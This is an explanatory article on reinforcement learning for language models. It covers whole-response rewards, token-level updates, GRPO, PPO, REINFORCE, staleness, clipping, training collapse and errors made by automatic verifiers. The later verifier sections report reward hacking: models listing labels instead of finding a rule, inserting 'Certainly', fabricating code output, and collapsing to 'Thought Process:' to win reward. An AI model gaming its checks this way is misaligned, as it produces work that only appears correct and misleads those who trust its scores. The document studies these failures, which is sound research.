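# Whole-response rewards and token-level updates in training large language models: bias, noise and collapse

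## How a language model is trained on one score per response

A large language model writes text in units called tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It acquires most of its general ability by predicting the next token in a very large body of existing text. Developers then train it further, and one of their main tools is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each whole answer usually gets one score. A solution to a maths problem may run to ten thousand tokens and receive a single 1 or 0, depending on its final result. The algorithm adjusts the model one token at a time, because a language model computes only a probability for each possible next token.

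Training of this kind produced the reasoning models of 2025 and after. When it fails, a run typically improves for hundreds of steps before the reward drops and stays down. Researchers disagree about whether the mismatch between one score and many token updates contributes to such failures, and their disagreement centers on details of the training procedure.

### One step on a maths problem

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on models trained to reason, gives this example problem: for a > 1, find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model receives the problem as its prompt and writes a response, which is the full sequence of tokens up to where it stops. It draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so a second attempt comes out differently from the first. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each problem.

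A verifier, in this case a simple program, finds the final answer in each response and compares it with the known solution. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. DeepSeek added a second reward, with equal weight, for keeping to a prescribed format. Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are right. The average reward is then 0.25, so each right response scored 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. The algorithm adjusts the model to make every token in the four right responses slightly more probable where it appeared, and every token in the twelve wrong ones slightly less probable. Training then continues with the adjusted model on the next problems.

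For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in the report, each such step covered 32 problems and therefore 512 responses, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first, and up to 65,536 later. Although each response received only one score, training raised accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Policy, baseline and advantage

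The technical name for the model in this setting is the policy: a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

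$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, the part of the response before position $t$. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give a response with probability 0.36. A thousand tokens with probability 0.9 each give a response with probability about 10⁻⁴⁶, so software adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities.

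The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, the average over all the responses that the policy might write. The gradient of that average is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the form from which the usual methods start:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

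The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change to the weights that makes token $y_t$ more probable at its position. The advantage, $A$, is a single number that sets the sign and size of that change. In its simplest form, it is the reward minus a baseline, which is roughly the expected reward. In the example, the baseline is 0.25 and the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25.

Without a baseline, wrong responses would have no effect, and a right response would be reinforced equally whether the model always solves the problem or solves it once in sixteen attempts. A baseline that does not depend on the response being scored leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes individual estimates less noisy. The group mean slightly violates this condition because it includes the response's own reward. This does little harm, since by Lambert's algebra, using the mean of the other fifteen responses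 would only multiply every advantage by 16/15.

### Old responses, bias and noise

The formula assumes that the current policy wrote the responses, but in practice an earlier version often wrote them. Writing responses of ten thousand tokens or more is the slowest step in the training loop, so developers try to make several updates from each round of sampling. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches of 512, with one update per batch. By the sixteenth update, the policy had already changed fifteen times since it wrote the responses.

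This gap between the sampling policy, which wrote the responses, and the policy now being trained is called staleness. It is larger when sampling and training run in parallel without waiting for each other. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides it into the part that builds up while a response is being generated and the part that builds up while the finished response waits to be used for training. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) distinguishes policy lag, the age of the sampling policy counted in updates, from policy drift, the distance that the token probabilities have moved. A policy can have more lag but less drift, since eight small updates can change these probabilities less than one large update.

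Stale samples, which come from an earlier version of the policy, can bias estimates of the current policy's expected reward. For example, consider a policy that makes a single choice between token A, which earns a reward of 1, and token B, which earns 0. The sampling policy picked each token half of the time. After some updates, the current policy picks A with probability 0.8, so its expected reward is 0.8. Averaging the rewards of the old samples gives an estimate of about 0.5, and a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to 0.5. The difference of 0.3 is bias, an error that more samples don't remove.

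Weighting each sample by its importance ratio removes the bias. This ratio is the sample's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy. For A it is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and for B it is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted rewards are 1.6 and 0, each half of the time, so their average is 0.8, which is the true value. But each weighted reward is 0.8 away from that average, while the unweighted rewards were only 0.5 away from theirs. This scatter is called noise, or variance, and its effect on the estimate shrinks with more samples. The weighted estimate is typically off by about 0.2 with 16 samples and by about 0.02 with 1,600.

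Likewise, a biased gradient points in the wrong direction on average, however large the batch is. A noisy gradient makes the steps erratic, but the errors tend to cancel over many steps, provided no single step is large enough to wreck the model.

For a whole response the importance ratio is a product, like the probability itself, and long products are unruly. If every token in a response of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more probable, the ratio for the response is about 21,000. If every token has become 1% less probable, it is about 0.00004. A handful of responses would then dominate the update. Most methods therefore give each token a ratio of its own:

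$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the sampling policy. Hu and colleagues spell out what this does and does not correct. It corrects the choice of each token after a given prefix. The prefixes themselves still come from the sampling policy, so a line of reasoning that the current policy would hardly ever begin keeps its old share of the update. The token ratio thus accepts some bias in return for much less noise.

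### Clipping

Importance ratios do not stop the policy from running far away from the samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated updates on the same data often led to destructively large changes. Their method, PPO, limits this by clipping. For each token it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

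where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ by the nearest edge of the range. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 the edges are 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose a token had probability 0.20 when it was sampled and now has 0.30, a ratio of 1.5. If its advantage is positive, the policy has already moved far enough in the wanted direction. The expression is flat there, so the token contributes no gradient to the update. If its advantage is negative, the policy has moved the wrong way, and the token keeps its full gradient, which lowers its probability. Below a ratio of 0.8, tokens with a negative advantage drop out of the update and tokens with a positive one stay in.

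Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robots, long before anyone applied it to reasoning models. On a scale where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the best result, training without clipping or any other restraint scored −0.39, and clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82. This is strong evidence for some restraint, but it comes from small networks with two layers of 64 units each.

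Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale but Stable* that clipping applies only to the token that the sampling policy drew and puts no limit on the rest of the vocabulary. There is also no agreed setting for $\varepsilon$. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a value of 10 for one stage of training, which in the formula above would clip only ratios over 11. The paper explains that a low value cuts off the gradients of many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one may cause instability.

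### The GRPO objective

PPO gives each token its own advantage, with the help of a second network that predicts, at every position, how much reward is still to come. For language models that network is about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives after the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the same company, replaced it with the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. The result is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the method behind most of the work on this question:

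$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\frac{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}}{G\,|y_i|}\right]$$

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the sampling policy's responses to them. $G$ is the number of responses in a group, and $i$ indexes them. $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $t$ indexes those tokens. $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's importance ratio, $\varepsilon$ is the clip range, and $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$. The advantage $A_i$ is $r_i$ minus the group's mean reward $\bar r$, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma_r$ of the group's rewards. With 4 right responses out of 16, the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all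 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The last term, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model, usually the model before this training, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. $\beta$ was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) omits the term from GRPO, as do many recent reasoning runs.

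The advantage $A_i$ has no token index $t$, so it is the same for every token in a response. The ratio and the clipping differ from token to token.

*DeepSeekMath*, which first used GRPO, limited responses to 1,024 tokens and made a single update after each round of sampling. At that update the current policy and the sampling policy are the same, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. A year later, DeepSeek allowed responses up to 64 times as long and made sixteen updates per round.

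### What collapse looks like

Two features of current systems widen the gap between the policies. First, many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. Second, developers tend to run sampling and training as separate programs, because fast text generation and gradient computation require different software. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical. Yang and colleagues therefore split the logarithm of the importance ratio into one part due to policy updates and another due to this training-inference mismatch.

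On a reward curve, collapse is a steep fall after a long period of improvement, with no recovery. YSS and colleagues define it as a drop in reward to below half of its value within 50 update steps that lasts for at least 10 steps. In four of their runs, on models with about four billion weights, this happened between steps 160 and 600. Yang and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in how often the sampling program received new weights. When it received them after every step, the score on a test benchmark held near 0.30. When it received them after every eighth step, the score climbed to about 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14 by step 449.

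Entropy collapse is different from reward collapse, and a run can have either one without the other. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. In an entropy collapse it falls, and the policy narrows until it writes nearly the same thing every time. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed runs, Verma (2026) reports an entropy collapse in a search agent at step 30. In the runs of YSS and colleagues, entropy instead rose sharply as the reward collapsed.

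### The response and the token

A single score for a whole response does not distinguish its good parts from its bad ones. Hu and colleagues note that a failed attempt can contain useful intermediate steps, which its negative advantage penalises along with the mistake. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of a related training method, lists this among the main limitations of GRPO, since a single number makes it extremely hard to tell which tokens deserve credit.

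Two different formulas are called the GRPO objective. *DeepSeekMath* writes it with one importance ratio per token, while *DeepSeek-R1* writes it with one ratio for the entire response. The choice hardly matters for responses sampled from the current model, because the logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. When responses were sampled from an earlier version of the model, the two formulas weight and clip the same response differently. GSPO, a later variant of GRPO, uses one ratio for the whole response.

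Training gives each response a single score but computes an update for every token. When a response has thousands of tokens and was sampled from a policy that has since changed, does using its score to update every token push the model in a wrong direction, only make its path more erratic, or do no harm worth worrying about?

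## To 2024: the whole response as one action, or every token as an action

When responses are sampled from the current policy, giving every token the whole response's score does not bias the gradient estimate. The proof is a short piece of algebra, and its essentials were published by 1992. Until 2024, researchers argued instead about how much noise the single score adds and whether reducing that noise justified training a second neural network.

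### Two descriptions with the same gradient

Reinforcement learning describes a learner as taking actions in states. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) defines a language model's state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and its action as the choice of the next token. A response of a thousand tokens is then a thousand actions. Alternatively, the whole response can count as one action, with the prompt as the state. This makes the task a bandit problem, in which a single action is followed by a single reward.

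In the one-action description, the expected reward is a sum over all possible responses:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

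The method that uses this formula is REINFORCE. It samples a response, computes the reward, and moves the weights by the quantity in the brackets. Because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, that quantity splits into one term per token:

$$R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

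The left side is the update for one action with reward $R(y)$. The right side is the update for $T$ actions that each receive the same reward $R(y)$. The two are equal for every response, so copying the reward to every token adds no bias or noise to the one-action update.

It may still seem wrong to penalise a good token because the response later failed. The value of a token is the average reward over all the ways in which the policy might finish the response after it. The reward of one response is a single sample from that average. A good token therefore takes some undeserved penalties, but over many responses its average update reflects its value. If a token makes no difference to the reward, its updates cancel out, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens $v$ add up to 1:

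$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

For the same reason, a baseline that does not depend on the token adds no bias.

The argument holds only if the responses come from the current policy and every token has equal weight. Reusing old responses violates the first condition, and GRPO's division by response length violates the second.

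### An example with three tokens

Suppose a policy writes three tokens, each either A or B. The reward is 1 if the first two are both A and 0 otherwise, so the third token doesn't affect the reward. Each position has one adjustable number, its logit $\theta_t$, which sets the probability of A there to $1/(1+e^{-\theta_t})$. All three logits start at 0, so A initially has probability 0.5 at each position.

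Raising a logit makes A more probable and B less so. The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if the policy wrote A, and −0.5 if it wrote B. REINFORCE multiplies this by the reward. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same rule for units that output 0 or 1 at random: the reward times the difference between the output and its probability. The eight possible responses are equally likely, and only two of them earn anything:

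| Response | Reward | Update to first logit | Update to second logit | Update to third logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AAB | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all eight | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

The expected reward is $p_1 p_2$, the probability that the first two tokens are both A. Its derivative with respect to the first logit is $p_1(1-p_1)p_2$ = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, which matches the average update. For the third logit, both the derivative and the average update are 0.

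Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) used this kind of enumeration to check their software in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*. They listed every possible sequence of actions in a small task, weighted each by its probability, and compared the result with the exact derivative. Checking by random sampling would have needed billions of draws, even on a tiny problem.

The third logit should not move, but a quarter of the responses move it up or down by 0.5. This noise gives its update a variance of 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.0625.

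### How the noise grows with length

If 1,000 irrelevant tokens follow the two that matter, the true gradient stays the same, but each irrelevant token adds 0.0625 to the total variance, which rises from about 0.16 to about 62.6. Reducing the typical error to the size of the gradient then requires averaging over about 2,000 responses, compared with 5 when each response has three tokens.

A baseline equal to the expected reward, 0.25, lowers the variance for each irrelevant token to 0.047 and reduces the 2,000 responses to 1,500. In general, this baseline removes a fraction $q$ of the variance on irrelevant tokens, where $q$ is the policy's success rate. That is a quarter here, but it would be 90% for a policy that succeeds nine times out of ten.

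A separate baseline for each prefix can do much better. The expected reward is 1 once the policy has written AA, and 0 after any other first two tokens. With this expected reward as the baseline, the third token's update is exactly zero every time. For a real language model, a second network predicts the expected reward, as in PPO. This network is called a critic or value function.

### REINFORCE reaches text

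REINFORCE used one reward for many separate decisions from the start. Williams considered networks of many random units that all receive the same reward, and proved that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward. He then extended the result to episodes of several time steps with a single reward at the end by copying the network once per time step, which turns the episode into one pass through a larger network. His theory allows many baselines but provides no basis for choosing among them.

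Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook brought the method to text generation in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). Translation models at the time learned to predict the next word of a human translation, but researchers judged them by BLEU, which measures the overlap between a complete translation and a reference. The team treated each word as an action and used the final score as the reward for every word. A small additional model predicted the reward at each position, and they used this prediction as the baseline.

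Plain REINFORCE from a random start never worked in their experiments. With a vocabulary of around 10,000 words, a random policy almost never writes a sentence worth reinforcing. So they began with a model already trained to predict the next word. They applied REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence, then extended it back a few words at a time until it covered the whole sentence. This raised BLEU on German-English translation from 17.74 to 20.73.

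*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) objected that the method assumes every word has the same reward as the full sentence, "which is not true in general". Liu and colleagues instead estimated each word's value separately, by letting the model finish the sentence several times from that point and averaging the scores. Individual words do differ in value, but the shared reward does not bias the update, as the algebra above shows. The extra samples reduce noise. Liu and colleagues reported faster and more stable training, but they had also dropped the gradual schedule of Ranzato and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from scoring words separately.

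Others looked for a better baseline for the whole response. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018), a survey, describes self-critical sequence training, where the baseline is the reward of the text the model writes when it always picks the most probable next word. A sampled text then gains probability only if its reward is higher than that baseline. The method needs no second network, and the survey reports low variance.

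### What a critic buys and what it costs

A training algorithm can use a critic in two ways, only one of which can introduce bias. In the three-token example, an accurate critic predicts a reward of 0.25 before the first token, 0.5 after an A, and 0 after a B. The algorithm can use the change in this prediction as the first token's advantage: 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B. Multiplying these by 0.5 and −0.5 respectively gives an update of 0.125 in both cases. The update is correct every time, without noise, and the algorithm does not need the final reward to compute it.

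Now suppose the critic has learned only the average reward and predicts 0.25 after every prefix. Its prediction then changes by 0 whichever token comes first, so the first logit never moves, even though A is the better choice. This error is bias, because sampling more responses does not remove it. If the algorithm instead keeps the real final reward and uses the critic only as a baseline, the average update is still 0.125 despite the bad predictions.

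*An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) compared the two uses on text. The researchers expected the critic's predictions to give lower variance than REINFORCE "at the cost of significant bias", since the critic is imperfect and learns at the same time as the policy. To help the critic, they gave it the reference translation as input. They still had to train it on targets from a slowly changing copy of itself, because training did not work at all without them.

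Their results were mixed. On a German-English dataset of about 153,000 sentence pairs, the BLEU scores were 20.92 for REINFORCE with a simple baseline, 21.66 when the critic's predictions replaced the reward, and 22.24 when the critic served only as the baseline. On an English-French dataset of over 12 million examples, the score was higher when the critic's predictions replaced the reward (30.85) than when the critic served only as the baseline (29.83). Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that noisy updates had helped on the smaller dataset by preventing the model from memorising it, and they took the results on the larger dataset as better evidence for the critic.

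PPO made the critic standard in language model training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version of training on human judgments. People picked the best of four continuations of a text, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and PPO trained the language model to write text that the reward model scored highly. PPO treats every token as an action, and a setting, $\lambda$, controls how much it relies on the critic's predictions. At $\lambda$ = 1, PPO uses the real final reward, with the critic only as a baseline. At $\lambda$ = 0, it uses only the change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next.

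### The return to REINFORCE in 2024

In February 2024, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* that PPO was poorly suited to this task. It can require four large models in memory at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. Its designers meant it to reduce very noisy updates in games and robotics, where the policy starts out random. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues added that the evidence of REINFORCE being too noisy for text also came from models that started out random or weak.

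A pre-trained language model already puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, which lowers the noise. In the three-token example, raising the policy's probability of writing A in the third position from 0.5 to 0.99 would reduce the variance there from 0.0625 to about 0.0025. Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that reducing noise further was not worth the added bias.

They tested this by training a model with seven billion weights at four values of $\lambda$. The reward was highest at $\lambda$ = 1, where the critic cannot bias the update, and fell with each lower value (0.95, 0.5 and 0). They also removed clipping without hurting performance. Clipping had affected less than 5% of the training signal on average, which suggests that the policy changed little between sampling and updating.

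They went on to question the many-action description itself. The reward model scores only finished responses, and nothing unpredictable happens between tokens, because the next state is just the old text with one more token. They therefore treated the response as one action, and compared four methods on a summarisation dataset (TL;DR) and a dialogue dataset (HH). The scores are win rates, the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's text to a reference text:

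| Method | How it sets the advantage | TL;DR | HH, Pythia model | HH, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | per token, partly from the critic's predictions | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | per token, final reward minus a learned baseline for each prefix | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | per response, reward minus the average reward so far in training | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
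| RLOO, four responses | per response, reward minus the average of the other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO stands for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, because each response's baseline leaves out its own reward.

Ahmadian and colleagues took these results as evidence that treating each token as an action is unnecessary. But vanilla policy gradient also does this, and it comes within three points of REINFORCE on every dataset. The two methods have the same expected gradient on fresh samples, so the small gap between them must come from their baselines, tuning or chance. The gap between these two methods and PPO is larger, and the critic is the more likely cause, since clipping made little difference in the separate test.

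Even that conclusion needs some caution. On the dialogue dataset, the Llama model's replies averaged 16.5 tokens after PPO, against 47.2 after REINFORCE and 60.6 after RLOO, so better tuning might have improved PPO's score. The replies were also short for every method. If noise grows in proportion to length, as in the example, a reasoning model's 10,000-token response would have more than a hundred times the variance of a 60-token reply. The experiment shows that a pre-trained model can be trained without a critic when replies are short, but not whether this holds when they are long.

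*DeepSeekMath*, also from February 2024, dropped the critic for more practical reasons: it was large and hard to train. GRPO uses the freed resources to draw more samples. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses to each question and scored them with a reward model. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition problems in MATH, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the grade-school problems in GSM8K.

GRPO treats each token as an action, as PPO does, while RLOO treats the whole response as one action. The difference matters little when responses are sampled from the current model, because both methods give every token the reward of its response minus a group average, and GRPO then rescales the result. DeepSeek made only one update per round of sampling, so its responses always came from the current model and the choice did not yet have practical consequences.

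## Early 2025: automatic checkers, and how reliable one score per response is

The derivations so far assume that the score is right. In *DeepSeekMath*, the score came from a reward model. From early 2025, most work on reasoning used verifiers instead, and researchers began to measure how often these programs make mistakes and how those mistakes affect training.

### From reward models to verifiers

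A policy trained against a reward model for thousands of steps tends to produce more of whatever that model overrates. If the model scores confident wording too highly, for example, the policy's answers become more confident, whether or not they are right. Researchers call this reward hacking. DeepSeek observed it in large training runs, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives it as the reason for scoring maths, code and logic problems only with fixed rules. A month earlier, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had described a mixed system that used rules for maths answers, test cases for code, and a reward model for free-form answers and creative writing. Training on automatic checks such as rules and test cases is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

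A verifier can still reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of these errors and found that the type of error depends mostly on what the verifier checks and who built it.

Programs that compare a final answer with a reference err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of an angle written as 0.5π where the reference has 90°. Gupta and Joshi report that, in that paper's tests, such programs wrongly rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers in maths and 42% to 65% in general science. At least 99% of the maths answers they accepted were correct. *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct.

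In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was an error. Four widely used verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. One of them also accepted any whole number that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, because its tolerance grew with the size of the answer.

Code tests tend to accept too many programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, accept 15.3% of the programs that a larger test suite rejects, although only about half of those programs turned out to be wrong. Language models that act as judges also lean towards accepting, and some approve a response that consists of a single colon. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right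 ones, while a rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses and errors that cancel out. These count as false positives only if the reward is meant to measure the reasoning rather than the answer.

An occasional lucky response does little lasting harm, because a step that usually leads to wrong answers still loses probability on average. A faulty method that reliably produces the expected answer is more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark where the model should find a general rule, but the verifier checks only the labels that the rule assigns to given examples. Models trained with such rewards learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Scoring each step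 separately can catch some faulty methods, but the step scores also contain errors.

### What random errors do

Let $R$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the verifier accepts wrong responses with probability $a$ and rejects right ones with probability $b$, and that nothing else about the response matters. The expected observed reward is then

$$(1-b)R + a(1-R) = a + (1-a-b)R$$

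The constant $a$ does not affect the average gradient, for the same reason that a baseline does not. The remaining term is the true reward times $1-a-b$, so the average gradient keeps its direction and shrinks by that factor. With $a$ = 0.05 and $b$ = 0.20, a right response gets an average reward of 0.80 and a wrong one 0.05, and the average gradient is 75% of its true size. If $a+b$ = 1, the verdict gives no information about whether the response is right, and the average gradient is zero. If $a+b$ is greater than 1, the average gradient reverses and training moves in the wrong direction.

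In the example with three tokens, these error rates lower the average update to the first logit from 0.125 to 0.094, while the noise in the third logit hardly changes. Because the useful part of the update is smaller relative to the noise, training needs about 1.7 times as many responses to reach the same relative accuracy.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which the errors change. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that the full factor is

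$$(1-a-b)\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards for the problem and $\tilde\sigma$ that of the observed ones. With the same error rates, the factor is 0.76 on a problem that the policy solves 25% of the time, 0.50 at 90%, and 0.18 at 99%. Correct rewards hardly vary on a problem that the policy almost always solves, so dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges the update. False rejections add variation and remove most of that enlargement.

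Wrong rejections can also produce updates when there should be none. If all 16 responses in a group are right and the verifier accepts them all, each gets an advantage of zero. If it rejects three of them, those three get −2.08 each and the others get 0.48 each. When the rejections are random, these advantages cancel over many groups, but within a single group they only add noise.

### When the errors follow a pattern

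The result changes if the verifier's mistakes depend on length, format or style. Suppose the verifier in the three-token example accepts every response that ends in A, as well as every correct response. Half of the wrong responses end in A, so the false-positive rate is 0.5. If those errors were random, the average updates to the three logits would be 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0. Because the errors depend on the last token, the updates are 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.1875. The errors therefore bias the update, and the logit for the irrelevant third token moves three times as fast as the other two. As the policy learns to end in A, the verifier accepts nearly everything, and the first two logits stop moving.

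Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such patterns on sums of decimal numbers, where they could always compute the true answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with a correct verifier or with one type of deliberate error. The table gives the percentage of right answers on new problems:

| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
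|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common maths format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

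The models learned to avoid the rejected format with little harm. When the verifier rejected all answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese. Systematic false positives did far more harm. When the verifier rewarded "Certainly", a harmless opening, the models adopted it and then stopped improving, because almost every response already earned the reward. When it rewarded "Python", they wrote code and invented its output, which produced wrong sums.

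Egashira and colleagues then tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers. A phrase caused collapse if it was common at the start of training and tended to appear in worse-than-average responses. Phrases that tended to appear in such responses but were rare at the start faded without harm. The overall error rate was therefore a poor predictor of collapse. Errors tied to length did less harm. When the verifier accepted wrong responses within a certain range of lengths, training mostly just slowed down, except for ranges around 300 tokens, the length responses were converging to anyway.

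In these collapses, unlike the ones on long responses, true accuracy falls while the observed reward stays high, because the policy still produces responses that the verifier rewards. A lasting fall in the observed reward is harder to explain by verifier errors, and runs also collapse when the verifier makes no known errors.

Accidental errors can have the same effect as planted ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language model as judge in which 94% of the responses ended up as the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted.

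### Training on flipped rewards

In the first large test of random errors, Qwen2.5-7B tolerated more of them than Llama-3.1-8B. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reversed the rewards for a fixed share of questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. At 50%, where the formula gives a gradient of zero, it did not learn. Llama collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower progress.

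Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended the formula into a theory of entire training runs. If $a+b$ is below 1, errors change the speed of learning but not the final accuracy. Their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems confirmed that learning stops when $a+b$ is near 1 and reverses when it is higher.

But the difference in speed can be large. In their equations, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² after t steps if the verifier never rejects a right answer, and only to 1/t if it sometimes does. Cutting that share by a factor of 100 takes about 10 times as many steps in the first case and 100 times as many in the second. With a fixed budget, the second run would end with lower accuracy, even if unlimited training could close the gap. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on grade-school problems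 with two small Qwen2.5 models, and the gap persisted with many more responses per problem.

El Mansouri and colleagues, who trained with the penalty for moving away from the reference model, found a further reason for lower final accuracy. Errors weaken the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so the two balance at a lower accuracy. With $a$ = 0.3 and $b$ = 0.4, Qwen3-4B reached 24.9% on competition maths, compared with 52.2% with correct rewards, but Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points at the same error rates. The lack of clipping in these runs may account for part of the loss, since Gupta and Joshi note that a short test with clipping restored about 6 points.

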